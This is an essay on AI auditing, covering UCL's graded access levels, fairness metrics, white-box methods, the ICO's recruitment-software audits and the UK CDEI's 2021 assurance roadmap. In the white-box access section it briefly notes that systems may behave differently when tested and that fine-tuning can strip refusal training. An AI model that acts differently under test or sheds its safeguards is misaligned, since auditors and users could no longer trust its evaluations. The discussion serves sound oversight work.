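½ × [(FPR of A − FPR of B) + (TPR of A − TPR of B)]

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of qualified applicants whom the model selects. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects, here 5 of 50 in A (10 per cent) and 3 of 70 in B (4.3 per cent). The result is ½ × [5.7 − 20], or about −7 percentage points, so A does worse on average. Unqualified applicants do better in A than in B, but the average doesn't show this. If their gap had been as large as the 20-point gap for qualified applicants, the measure would have been zero and the model would have looked fair.

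The two comparisons disagree because A has more qualified applicants. A model that treats the groups identically, selecting 80 per cent of qualified people and 10 per cent of unqualified people in each, would select 45 people from A and 31 from B. To select equal numbers, it would have to treat equally qualified people in the two groups differently. Koshiyama and colleagues note that no algorithm can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once.

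Even true outcomes may not show which group is disadvantaged, because they depend on someone's judgement of who was qualified. Suppose the outcomes came from managers who had wrongly marked 20 people in B as unqualified. B would then have 50 qualified applicants, of whom the model selected between 27 and 30. Its rate would fall from 90 per cent to between 54 and 60, below A's 70, making B the disadvantaged group. The auditor would have to ask how the managers made their judgements to notice this, but the scale ranks such evidence about process lowest.

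Auditors may also receive data that is incomplete or has been coarsened to protect people's privacy. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* describes how such conditions affected the findings of simulated audits, including audits of software that advises on parole. The UCL levels reflect whether an auditor has the data, but not its quality.

The table gives recruitment as a typical application for Level 3 and credit scoring for Level 4, but the 2024 paper doesn't explain why. An auditor who followed the table would stop at 40 against 30 and not find out about the qualified applicants. The paper also says that New York's law on hiring software requires Level 4 access, although the law relies on comparing selection rates, which the table puts at Level 3.

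An employer could also hide a problem at Level 3 by adjusting the scores afterwards until the groups' results look balanced, as *The argument for holistic AI audits* describes. Adjusting scores according to protected characteristics is illegal under the US Civil Rights Act of 1991, but an auditor who saw only the final results would find nothing wrong.

### When the evidence is thin

Two hundred applicants may also be too few to prove anything. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur treat an audit as a statistical test that, like a trial, has to start from a presumption.

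An auditor might assume that the hiring model selects from both groups at the same underlying rate. If so, a gap of ten points or more would still occur by chance about 14 per cent of the time. Statisticians usually want that figure to be below 5 per cent before they reject the assumption, so the model passes. Another auditor might assume that the true gap is larger than some permitted limit, say five points, and ask the vendor to prove otherwise. An observed gap of ten points can't prove that, so the model fails on the same evidence.

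With 200 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the first auditor would have rejected the presumption of equality. A vendor who benefits from that presumption therefore has a reason to hand over as little data as possible. Cen and Alur recommend choosing the presumption based on who should bear the burden of proof. The UCL framework has no equivalent recommendation. It specifies which measure auditors can calculate at each level, but not how much data they need to rely on it.

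### Who should have full access?

Level 7, the last column of the UCL table, gives internal auditors full access. Koshiyama and colleagues explain that this level would require a company to disclose more and might require agreements on confidentiality, intellectual property and data sharing. They consider it "more appropriate" for a company's own auditors or in-house consultants, but they do not rule out external auditors.

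Elsewhere in the paper, however, they suggest white-box auditing for systems with medium to high risks, and give self-driving vehicles as the typical case. Together, these suggestions mean that the most dangerous systems would get the most thorough audits from the least independent auditors. This pairing describes common practice fairly well, but that is a poor reason to recommend it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* also finds that internal teams may have full access while outside researchers often have only black-box access.

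Casper and colleagues argue the opposite. Black-box tests can prove that a system is faulty but never that it is sound, because they can miss rare failures. A product may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's cars, for example, passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the tests.

White-box access gives auditors better ways to search for problems. They can use *gradients*, which show how a small change to any part of an input would alter the output. A program can follow gradients towards a failure, while a black-box auditor has to guess, or estimate the gradients from many queries. White-box auditors can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of that training. Auditors can therefore use fine-tuning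 to find abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed.

A third is to study the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern, but white-box access lets the auditor check whether the model's internal activity reveals that a user is conservative or liberal. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander to users' politics. Casper and colleagues admit that such tools are imperfect. A capable chatbot also probably keeps track of what users have told it, so auditors may rarely find that this information is absent.

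Companies have real reasons to limit access, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) set out several in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learn how to get around the filters, and this knowledge could leak. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design. An evaluator who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another, and supervising evaluators takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks.

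Casper and colleagues suspect that companies also have less respectable motives, since a thorough audit could expose poor performance or careless management and lead to lawsuits. They report that in 2021 Google lobbied the European Union against giving auditors direct access to source code, arguing that there would always be better methods, such as testing inputs and outputs. Sandvig and colleagues had also doubted that reading code would reveal much. But gradients and fine-tuning let an auditor experiment on the trained model, so doubts about reading code hardly apply to these methods.

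Cen and Alur take a position in between, wanting every auditor to have at least black-box access, and more where the question requires it. They point out that the same training data or procedure can produce many different models, so studying either alone can't establish how the final product behaves, though it can reveal bad decisions. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An earlier audit of the objective, which is Level 6 on the UCL scale, might have made the company justify that weighting. Even so, Cen and Alur think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because auditors can't devise a new procedure for every system.

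Much of the disagreement is about secrecy, and Casper and colleagues suggest practical ways to protect it. A company can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors run white-box tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy it. Auditors can work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts can bind them to confidentiality, as they bind financial auditors. Companies already trust employees whom competitors regularly try to recruit. The interfaces still need work, since a flexible one may reveal enough to reconstruct the model. The UCL paper gave confidentiality agreements as a reason to keep full access inside the company, but Casper and colleagues would use the same agreements to extend that access to outside auditors.

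*The argument for holistic AI audits* also departs from the table's pairing. It describes auditors as independent and free from conflicts of interest, and says audits are most valuable with white-box access.

Later proposals separate things that the seven levels combine. Charnock and colleagues separately grade access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for testing, and then group them into three overall levels. An evaluator with excellent access and four days may learn less than one with ordinary access and a month. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade the confidence that an audit can provide. At the lowest of their four levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues don't think the top two levels are feasible yet. This scale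 is probably more useful to a reader of an audit report, since it shows how much the conclusion depends on what the company told the auditors.

### General-purpose models and agents

The main tables in the 2022 and 2024 papers are nearly identical, although chatbots came into wide use between the two. Their examples, such as sales forecasting and credit scoring, all have a fairly clear task, and the framework assumes that an auditor can compare a prediction with a true outcome. A language model has no single task. *Auditing LLMs* explains that other people can adapt a model for anything from checking spelling to creative writing. There is no one correct answer *y* for a short story, and a company that audits the original model can't foresee every use.

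Responsibility is also divided. One company may train the model, another may write the instructions that turn it into a recruitment assistant, and an employer may connect the assistant to its own files. The UCL researchers recognised that an algorithm's designer, coder, tester and operator would need separate obligations, but they left these for future work. Their levels of access describe one auditor examining one system.

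The gap is wider for *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as web browsers and email. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects an applicant after reading a web page about someone else with the same name. An auditor with access to the model's parameters, training data and objective might still not find the cause. The useful evidence would be the agent's instructions and the record of what it searched for and read. None of the seven levels mentions such records.

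*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to a system's logs, instructions, document stores and records of tool use, but not to the underlying model's parameters or training data. A business that has bought a model would typically have this kind of access. The UCL papers use the same term for access to training inputs and true outcomes, while Casper and colleagues use it for partial access to a model's internal workings. A report that mentions a "grey-box audit" without defining it could mean any of the three.

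The four verticals also barely cover dangerous abilities. A model that gives accurate and private help to someone planning a cyberattack, and explains every step clearly, might do well on most of them. Koshiyama and colleagues recommend *red teaming*, in which testers act as attackers to uncover unknown risks, and monitoring after launch. Both also apply to newer systems, but the framework gives no procedure for either. Holistic AI has since added tests for language models. According to its entry in the OECD's catalogue, these include standard sets of questions, red teaming and human review of the answers. The company still evaluates every system against the same five criteria.

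### Holistic AI and "the early research"

Kazim told Behrens that the researchers wrote the framework at UCL, tried it out, saw its value and then set up Holistic AI. The company says it was founded in 2020, and the preprint came out in 2021, which fits his account if the team had a working draft before it published. Neither the 2022 nor the 2024 paper reports the results of a pilot or any complete audit of a system in use, so outsiders can't judge what the trials showed.

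The researchers also had a commercial interest in auditing. The 2022 article names Koshiyama and Kazim as co-founders of the company, which sold audits, and the 2024 paper lists it among the authors' affiliations. Both papers predict a new auditing industry, which the later one says will grow exponentially. These predictions may well be right, but the researchers stood to profit from that growth.

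Holistic AI says in its biography of co-founder Adriano Koshiyama that he is "responsible for the early research on AI auditing, assurance, and risk management" and that the CDEI and the OECD have cited his work. Kazim went further in his interview, calling the framework "the reference piece for the field".

Research on auditing algorithms predates the 2021 University College London preprint. *Auditing Algorithms* appeared in 2014 and *Gender Shades* in 2018, and Google's researchers published a step-by-step method for internal audits in 2020. Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a systematic review from February 2021, found 62 algorithm audits in a search of more than 500 articles.

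Policy researchers had also taken up the subject. In August 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute brought together regulators and academics to work out what inspecting a platform's algorithms would require (*Inspecting social media algorithms*, 2020). That December, a policy paper from the Berlin research institute HIIG (2020) distinguished internal from external audits and argued that auditors need access to more than the model.

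Koshiyama and his co-authors made more careful claims than those in the company's biography. In their 2022 article, they cite a 1988 report on quality assurance for AI software and acknowledge that others had already carried out audits. They say those audits mainly measured a system's outcomes, while theirs covers several kinds of risk from the initial data to deployment. That description of earlier audits fits *Gender Shades* but not Google's framework, which already covered auditing throughout a product's development. Neither work is among the article's fifteen references.

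The UCL work was only part of the early research on AI auditing. Its most original part is probably the graded scale of access, which came years before similar scales for frontier models. The scale gave companies and auditors a way to state how much access an auditor had, although audits at its lower levels can identify the wrong group as disadvantaged.

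## The Information Commissioner's Office as auditor of AI

The University College London framework defines levels of access that an auditor can have to a system but gives nobody a right to that access, which a regulator may have. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces UK laws on how organisations use information about people. The main ones, according to the ICO's *Regulating AI* (2024), are the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018. Neither law is specific to AI, but software used to assess people nearly always uses personal data, so the ICO could start auditing it without a new law.

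### From blog posts to an audit toolkit

In November 2018 the ICO appointed Reuben Binns as its first postdoctoral research fellow in AI, and he led the team that built its auditing framework, according to ITPro's *ICO seeks expert input on AI regulation*. The following March, Binns and Gallo (2019), in *An overview of the Auditing Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed two components for the framework. *Governance and accountability* covered the measures an organisation must have in place to comply with the law. *AI-specific risk areas* covered what could go wrong in particular parts of an AI system and how to manage it. The framework was for the ICO's investigators and auditors, and for organisations that wanted to manage their risks.

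The team developed these ideas in 11 blog posts over eight months and asked readers to respond. The topics included human review, accuracy, discrimination and attacks that extract private data from a model. In *AI Auditing Framework Call for Input*, the ICO's technology director, McDougall, closed the series in October 2019 by warning companies that claimed to accept no data protection risk. Using AI often requires a choice between legal requirements, such as accuracy and fairness, so a company with zero tolerance for risk might be unable to use it. He wanted boards to decide how much risk to accept. They could record their reasons in a *data protection impact assessment*, which the law requires before an organisation uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk.

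The ICO published draft guidance in February 2020. According to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF, 2022), which consists of the ICO and three other regulators, the framework had three parts by 2022: audit tools for the ICO's investigators, detailed guidance for organisations on AI and data protection, and a toolkit to help organisations check their own systems.

The ICO (2023) made the investigators' toolkit public in August 2023 in reply to a freedom of information request. Several of its 13 areas, including human review, trade-offs, statistical accuracy and discrimination, match the 2019 blog posts. The ICO therefore seems to have built its framework mainly from its own research, and it published the draft before the University College London preprint of 2021.

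### What an ICO audit tests

ICO auditors take their criteria from the law. The toolkit lists each safeguard with a risk and a legal duty. For example, a company that buys an AI system should have written policies for it. The risk is that staff who know the rules only by word of mouth may misunderstand them and cause a data breach. For the legal duty, the ICO cites Articles 5(2) and 24 of the UK GDPR. The other rows below come from the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024).

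| Area | What the auditors look for | UK GDPR articles |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Written policies that staff can follow | 5(2), accountability; 24, the organisation's general responsibility |
| Collecting and keeping data | No more data than necessary, no incompatible new uses, and deletion in good time | 5(1)(a)–(e), the principles from fairness to limits on storage |
| Training and testing | Representative data, with separate data for testing | 5(1)(a) and (b); 5(2) |
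| Accuracy and bias | Regular checks and prompt correction | 5(1)(a)–(e); 25, data protection by design |

Some of these duties are still vague. Article 5 requires fair processing but doesn't specify how large a gap between men's and women's selection rates is unfair.

According to the ICO's guide to its AI audits, the auditors agree the scope with the organisation and read its policies and technical documents. They then spend three to five days interviewing staff and checking whether practice matches the documents. In a draft report, they rate each area and rank their recommendations by priority, and the organisation must accept, partly accept or reject each one. The guide says that such a short inspection "cannot be deemed to be conclusive". It lists policing, banking and financial audit among the auditors' backgrounds, but not machine learning.

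Most of these audits are voluntary, under section 129 of the Data Protection Act. Section 146 lets the ICO compel an organisation to submit to an audit by issuing an *assessment notice*.

### A review and a grant

Two of the University College London researchers, Kazim and Koshiyama, commented on the ICO's draft during its 2020 consultation and expanded their comments with a third author in Kazim, Denny and Koshiyama (2021), *AI auditing and impact assessment*. They welcomed the draft, especially its warning that a human reviewer who routinely approves a system's output is only a rubber stamp.

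The reviewers doubted that some of the advice was practical. Under the draft, developers were to describe a system's margins of error and identify the minimum data it needed in an impact assessment at the start of a project. But developers often have to build a few models before they know either. This objection is reasonable, but less serious because the draft's advice was also to keep the assessment up to date. The reviewers wanted the draft to rank its conflicting measures of fairness or say which suited each industry. They also asked for worked templates, clearer advice for each group of readers, and guidance on systems that forecast quantities or learn by trial and error.

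Kazim and colleagues' most important question was whether data protection rights were suited to the harms that AI causes. Someone checking whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Privacy and fairness can therefore conflict. They thought regulators would have to balance the two, and that applying existing data protection rules to AI would not be enough.

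The ICO also funded a project at University College London. According to the ICO's *Research on a tool to identify the adequate level of access*, the university aimed to develop a tool for identifying how much access an audit of an organisation's system needs. The ICO calls this a first step and describes a collaboration involving Cisco, Unilever, the Alan Turing Institute and the CDEI to investigate an "Algorithm Certification Service".

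The undated page lists the project as ongoing and mentions no funding amount, finished tool or certification service. The researchers' scale of seven access levels addresses the same question and had co-authors from three of these organisations, so it may have come out of this work. The grant shows that the ICO was interested in the research, but not that it adopted the scale for its own audits.

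### The audits of recruitment software

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the ICO audited companies that make AI tools for recruitment. Some tools searched databases for candidates, some scored CVs, and others assessed people through games or interview transcripts. The audits did not cover generative AI or the analysis of biometric data, such as emotion detection in video interviews. All the companies agreed to take part. The ICO (2024) said only that there were "several" when it announced the results in November 2024.

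The auditors made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97 per cent of them and partly accepted the other 3 per cent.

Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others collected information from millions of profiles on job sites and social media, usually without the candidates' knowledge. One company told people that it kept their profiles for a year, but it restarted the year whenever a profile changed, so it kept most of its database indefinitely.

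Several companies misunderstood their legal role. A *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, while a *processor* follows a controller's instructions and has fewer duties. Some vendors called themselves processors and tried to leave compliance to the recruiters. But a vendor that trains one central model on data about all its clients' candidates is a controller for that training.

Most vendors tested for bias, and many used the *four-fifths rule*, which requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. But several ran the test on guesses of candidates' gender and ethnicity, often based on their names.

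Wrong guesses about applicants' sex can hide a real difference in selection rates. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and the tool selects 40 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the tool fails. Now suppose the vendor guesses sex correctly for 80 per cent of each group, and its mistakes are unrelated to who gets selected. One-fifth of the people it labels as men are women, so the selection rate for that group is 38 per cent. The rate for those it labels as women is 32 per cent, which raises the ratio to 84 per cent, and the tool passes.

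The ICO told these vendors to collect accurate information from candidates instead. It praised one that asked for demographic details in an optional survey after the assessment. This partly resolves the conflict between privacy and fairness that Kazim and colleagues described, but candidates can decline, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. The ICO also wrote that employers' equality records on new hires would be more accurate than guesses, but that reusing them to test an AI tool would probably break data protection law's rule against using data for incompatible new purposes, which makes a bias audit harder.

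### How much the audits changed

The ICO said in its press release that it had followed up with the organisations and confirmed that they had implemented its recommendations. In its full report, however, it described following up with "certain organisations" that still had significant risks, and confirmed only that they had done work towards implementing the recommendations. The report is probably safer to rely on. The companies rated the audits at 9 or more out of 10 for improving their understanding and helping them reduce risks, but those scores don't show whether job applicants benefited.

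The auditors worked mainly from policies, interviews and design documents. The report's list of methods doesn't include running the tools on test applications, so the findings about accuracy and bias seem to rest largely on the vendors' own tests. This level of access is close to the lowest on the University College London scale. The auditors still found unlawful data collection and bad contracts, which black-box tests could easily have missed.

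Auditing vendors also did not establish how employers used the products. One vendor had launched a tool after showing only that it was "at least better than random". The ICO accepted that the tool gave managers limited, indicative grades that they could correct, but said such a standard would usually be unlawful if the AI made decisions alone.

The ICO then examined employers in *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026 (DLA Piper, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment*, 2026). The report draws on evidence from more than 30 employers who volunteered to talk to the regulator. It found that many were probably making decisions about candidates with no meaningful human involvement, and without all the safeguards the law requires for such decisions. For those employers, a vendor's assurance that a manager makes the final decision is weak evidence of meaningful human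 involvement. The ICO described this work as "not an audit or investigation", so it provides weaker evidence about any single employer than the 2024 audits do about the vendors.

### Legal powers and their limits

The ICO has advantages over the other auditors described so far. It can compel an audit, unlike the researchers who tested facial-analysis products, and it can take enforcement action if it finds a serious breach. It charges nothing for audits, so it doesn't depend on audit fees from the companies it examines.

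In practice the ICO still depends on companies' goodwill. When it released its toolkit in 2023, it withheld the full audit reports, arguing that companies would be less willing to cooperate if it disclosed what they had told it in confidence. It is also a crime for ICO staff to disclose such information without authority. The public normally gets a summary, such as the ICO's *MeVitae Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report* (2021). For the recruitment audits, the ICO published combined findings and called one of its case studies "Organisation A", so employers can't tell from the report which product to avoid.

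The ICO's remit is also narrow. Discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 is a separate legal question from fairness under data protection law, so a company could satisfy the ICO's auditors and still break the Equality Act. An AI system that uses no personal data is outside the ICO's remit, even if it is dangerous.

Campaigners think the ICO makes too little use of its powers. Open Rights Group's *ICO's failure to enforce is putting the public at risk* criticises the ICO for doing very little private-sector work on complex matters such as AI and profiling. The group's *ICO Alternative Annual Report* (2024) attributes weak enforcement partly to limited resources and political pressure. The recruitment audits, published the same month, are a substantial exception, but they were voluntary and took about ten months to cover "several" vendors in one industry.

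### Could other auditors share the work?

In 2022 the ICO considered this problem with the other members of the DRCF, which are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator Ofcom. Their discussion paper, which they stressed was not policy, drew on 14 interviews and two workshops. Some people they consulted thought regulators could never audit algorithms on the scale required.

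The paper distinguishes three types of audit. A *governance audit* checks policies and documents, an *empirical audit* studies a system's inputs and outputs, and a *technical audit* examines its data, code and methods. The ICO's recruitment audits were mostly governance audits. The CMA used all three types when it investigated Google's plan to remove from its Chrome browser third-party cookies, the files that let advertisers track people between websites. Google agreed to test the replacement technology with the CMA and to appoint a trustee to monitor its internal processes.

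Private auditors could take on some of this work, but the people consulted feared a "wild west" in which anyone could sell an audit. The DRCF cites HireVue, which sold software for judging job interviews. HireVue hired an outside auditor and announced that the audit had found no bias. They had reportedly agreed to examine only one use of the product, which left out its controversial analysis of candidates' faces.

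The regulators put forward six possible roles for themselves:

- explaining how an outside audit could help a company demonstrate that it complies with the law
- issuing guidance on how to conduct audits and report the results
- helping standards bodies turn legal requirements into criteria that auditors can test
- giving auditors and the public a secure way to report harms
- accrediting auditors
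- letting companies test more systems under a regulator's supervision before launch.

Each approach has drawbacks. The courts sometimes make the final decision on whether a company has complied, so a regulator's guidance can't guarantee compliance. Some legal requirements may be impossible to reduce to a test. Accreditation could weaken accountability if accredited auditors don't have to disclose enough about their work.

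The regulators also recognised that an auditor paid by the company it audits has little incentive to find fault, and compared such auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. If a regulator relies on private audits, more systems get checked, but the regulator loses some control over the checking. The DRCF therefore suggested that private audits might work better as an addition to regulators' own audits than as a replacement.

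In financial regulation, which offers a middle course, the FCA can make a company pay for a report by an approved expert on a subject the FCA specifies. The company therefore cannot narrow the scope in the way HireVue reportedly did. The DRCF's paper suggests extending this model to digital companies. It lists the power for the FCA and, under the online safety bill then before Parliament, for Ofcom, but not for the ICO.

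## The UK's 2021 roadmap for AI assurance

In December 2021 the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*. No regulator has enough staff to inspect every AI system, so the roadmap proposed that private firms do much of the checking for a fee, as accountants do for company finances. It came in a short version for decision-makers and an extended version with more research and examples. A companion guide explained the techniques to practitioners.

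The government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in 2017 to encourage ethical innovation with AI and data. By 2021 it had 46 staff and an annual budget of £4.5 million, according to its *Two year review* (2021). In that review, the CDEI argued against a single regulator for AI because the technology poses different problems in different industries. Its November 2020 study of biased algorithms had called for industry standards and professional services to help organisations use algorithms fairly. The roadmap was a plan for building those services.

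### Trust that a system deserves

The CDEI's argument starts from the difference between trust and trustworthiness. Trust is misplaced when, for example, an employer relies on hiring software that wrongly rejects good applicants. Unjustified mistrust can also lead an employer to miss out on software that works well. *Justified trust* is trust in a system that deserves it.

The CDEI identifies two obstacles. The first is an information problem, because the employer can't easily find out whether the software works. The second is a communication problem, because whoever has the evidence must put it in a form the employer can use. An assurance provider is supposed to solve both, whereas a long technical report might solve only the first.

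The CDEI writes that assurance has to balance the cost of mistrust, the cost of misplaced trust and the cost of the assurance itself. In an invented example, an employer would gain £100,000 from a sound hiring tool and lose £300,000 from a faulty one, and believes that 70 per cent of such tools are sound. Buying without evidence would lose £20,000 on average (0.7 × £100,000 − 0.3 × £300,000), so the employer buys nothing. An auditor who could always tell sound tools from faulty ones would raise the average to a gain of £70,000, and the employer should be willing to pay up to that much for the audit. An auditor who also passed a third of the faulty tools would be worth £40,000, and one who passed every tool would be worth nothing.

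The CDEI gave two main reasons for leaving this work to a market. Companies that build or buy AI often lack the skills to examine it and have an interest in a favourable result. Regulators would not keep up with demand if they tried to do all the checking themselves. The CDEI therefore wanted established professional-services firms and start-ups to provide independent checks, and hoped for a thriving UK industry within five years, by December 2026. In the foreword, the technology minister, Chris Philp, described assurance tools as a "market-based complement to more formal regulation".

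There is fairly little evidence that mistrust was holding AI back. In the CDEI's survey, over a fifth of the organisations that planned to start using AI said uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility was a barrier. But an auditor can't remove that uncertainty if the law is unclear. The CDEI also pointed to the UK's cyber security industry, which employed 43,000 people full-time in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. Those figures show that firms can make money from assurance, but they don't measure whether computers became more secure.

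### From impact assessment to formal proof

In the extended roadmap the CDEI describes nine techniques and gives an example of each. The short version's diagram has eight, without risk assessment.

| Technique | What it does | The CDEI's example |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Anticipates effects on equality, human rights, the environment and so on | Canada's mandatory questionnaire for government departments, with 48 questions on risk and 33 on reducing it |
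| Impact evaluation | Studies such effects after launch | A Council of Europe human rights assessment, then in preparation |
| Risk assessment | Looks for risks to the business itself, such as damage to its reputation | Holistic AI's software |
| Bias audit | Checks a system's inputs and results for unfair bias | Etiq AI's testing software |
| Compliance audit | Reviews whether a company follows its own policies, outside rules or the law | Pass-or-fail audit criteria from the non-profit ForHumanity |
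| Certification | Attests that a product, organisation or person has met objective standards | A certificate from the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute |
| Conformity assessment | Checks before sale that a product meets the expectations specified for it | The UK medicines regulator's plans for AI in medical devices |
| Performance testing | Compares a system's performance with numerical targets | Fiddler's monitoring software |
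| Formal verification | Proves mathematically that a system meets a requirement | Imandra's automated reasoning software |

The order runs from questions that require judgement to questions with a definite answer. It is based on four dimensions, which are how observable, objective, explicit and certain the subject of an audit is. The TEA platform's *Understanding the Assurance Ecosystem*, training material adapted from the companion guide, reproduces these dimensions.

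Checking a lender's credit-scoring model could require the whole range of assurance techniques. An impact assessment can consider whether the model will push struggling families further into debt. A performance test can compare predicted defaults with actual ones. Formal verification might prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score.

The CDEI warns that nobody can formally guarantee that a system's results are fair. Someone could prove that changing only an applicant's sex never changes the decision, but a model that doesn't use sex as an input meets that condition automatically and may still disadvantage women through other variables.

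More mathematical assurance techniques give firmer results, but they do not necessarily address more important questions. A performance test shows whether a system meets its requirements, but not whether those requirements are right. The CDEI writes that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding or testing errors, so it recommends combining tests with risk and impact assessments.

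The spectrum doesn't specify who should do the work. Eight months earlier, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) had divided the techniques into two families. *Compliance assurance* compares a system with an existing standard and needs independent third parties. *Risk assurance* is an open-ended search for what could go wrong, and outsiders may help but need not be independent. The CDEI put bias audits among the risk techniques, so on this account a company could audit its own hiring software for bias. By December the CDEI had become stricter, writing that a company's self-assessment would often be too weak to justify other people's trust.

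### Who would have to act

The CDEI sorted the people involved into four groups:

- **The supply chain** consists of developers, executives who buy and deploy AI, staff who use it, and the people it affects.
- **Assurance providers** examine systems and report on them.
- **Independent researchers**, with journalists and activists, uncover risks and publicise them.
- **Supporting structures** are the governments, regulators, standards bodies and accreditation bodies that set requirements or check the checkers.

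An organisation can belong to more than one group. The Information Commissioner's Office, for instance, both issues guidance on AI and audits companies.

A table in the extended roadmap lists what each kind of actor does to demonstrate that a system is trustworthy. The entry for people affected by AI is "N/A". They are supposed to learn enough about a system to exercise their rights, but in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI)'s diagram of justified trust, the person who uses the assurance is an executive buying AI. A job applicant whom the software rejects has to rely on an audit that someone else ordered. In *Enabling trustworthy innovation by assuring AI systems* (2021), a post from the day of the launch, the CDEI expected employers to pass the evidence on to applicants.

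The CDEI then set six priorities.

| Priority | Problem in 2021 | What the CDEI wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Companies sought assurance mainly where their reputation was at stake | Companies that know which risks they answer for and ask for evidence about them |
| Market | A young, fragmented market served mostly developers | More providers, with the skills and independence that companies lack |
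| Standards | Many projects, few of them useful for measuring risk or managing AI | Agreed ways to measure risk, and a standard for managing AI |
| Profession | No clear model for training and accrediting AI auditors | A joint plan from professional and accreditation bodies |
| Regulation | Only some regulators had turned their concerns into requirements that an auditor could check | The same from regulators in other industries |
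| Independent research | Weak links between researchers and companies | Companies that open their systems to researchers |

Standards are the most developed part of the plan. The CDEI divided them into those that define terms, those that describe good management, those that specify how to measure something, and those that set a threshold for passing.

The CDEI wanted standards bodies to begin with standards for management and measurement, because people who disagree about how much bias is acceptable may still agree on how to measure it. Early sustainability certificates had similarly covered farming practices, which inspectors could observe more easily than their environmental effects. A company can manage its AI carefully and still sell a bad product, a weakness the CDEI partly addressed by recommending that auditors use several kinds of standard together.

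The CDEI suggested accrediting particular certification schemes before whole auditing firms, since a scheme requires agreement on only one area of practice. But even a single scheme needs a standard to certify against, so buyers in 2021 had little help telling good auditors from bad ones, although firms were already selling audits.

The CDEI's own commitments were mostly to advise and to bring people together. It promised a forum with accreditation and professional bodies, including the accountants' institute ICAEW, and support for a planned AI Standards Hub. It also promised to test assurance in its existing projects with police forces, local authorities and defence organisations. It hoped companies would offer researchers something like the "bug bounties" that software firms pay to people who report security flaws, as Twitter had done for algorithmic bias in July 2021.

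### The tensions it conceded

The CDEI listed five tensions that would remain even in a mature market:

- Regulators may want specific rules that they can enforce, while the government holds back. Ministers may fear setting the bar too low, or think that some questions of fairness aren't for the state to settle.
- Developers, buyers and regulators bear different shares of the risks and benefits of AI, so they disagree about how much caution is worthwhile.
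- Developers and the executives who buy their systems would each like the other to be responsible for the results.
- People who know too much about how a system works may game it, for example by tailoring a CV to the software.
- Companies want to look trustworthy and the public wants reassurance, so both may settle for explanations that soothe people and tell them nothing.

Two of these, the disagreements over caution and responsibility, had appeared in April in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *User needs for AI assurance* (2021). At the time, the CDEI hoped to resolve such tensions where possible. In December it wrote that they could be managed but would not go away.

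The CDEI also mentioned conflicts of interest and power struggles over standards as tensions, but neither was among the five it explained. Elsewhere, it discussed one conflict of interest, *ethics washing*, another term for audit-washing. Its remedy was to define clearly what assurance must cover and to hold companies to account for it.

The extended roadmap's two examples of failed assurance are Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests and the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The CDEI wrote that the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage-backed securities because they ignored correlated risk, the chance that many loans would fail together. It did not discuss the agencies' fees, which came from the issuers of those securities. A market of auditors paid by their clients has the same weakness, as the UK's digital regulators pointed out in 2022. The roadmap discusses developers'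 biased motives much more than auditors'.

The CDEI was more candid about how a well-meant audit can mislead. A certifier might certify a system where no standard exists, so that the certificate reflects only the certifier's opinion. An assessor might promise that a system will do no harm to society, which nobody can know, and the company might then stop looking for harm. An auditor might apply one measure of fairness everywhere, although a fair result in advertising is very different from a fair result in medicine.

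### What came from research

*The need for effective AI assurance* (Ahamat, Chang and Thomas, 2021), the CDEI's opening statement on assurance, reported that the CDEI had worked with a team at University College London to study how companies audit and assure AI. The team had run four pilots, building on its recent survey of approaches to auditing. The survey, which the statement did not name, was probably *Towards Algorithm Auditing*, the team's 2021 preprint and the university's main paper on the subject. Ghazi Ahamat, the CDEI official who co-wrote the statement, was also one of the preprint's 20 authors.

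The CDEI acknowledged the university team again when it published the roadmap. In the extended version, it describes the pilots as projects with private companies but doesn't name the companies or report any findings. The researchers' 2022 and 2024 papers contain no pilot results either, so outsiders can't tell how much the pilots shaped the roadmap.

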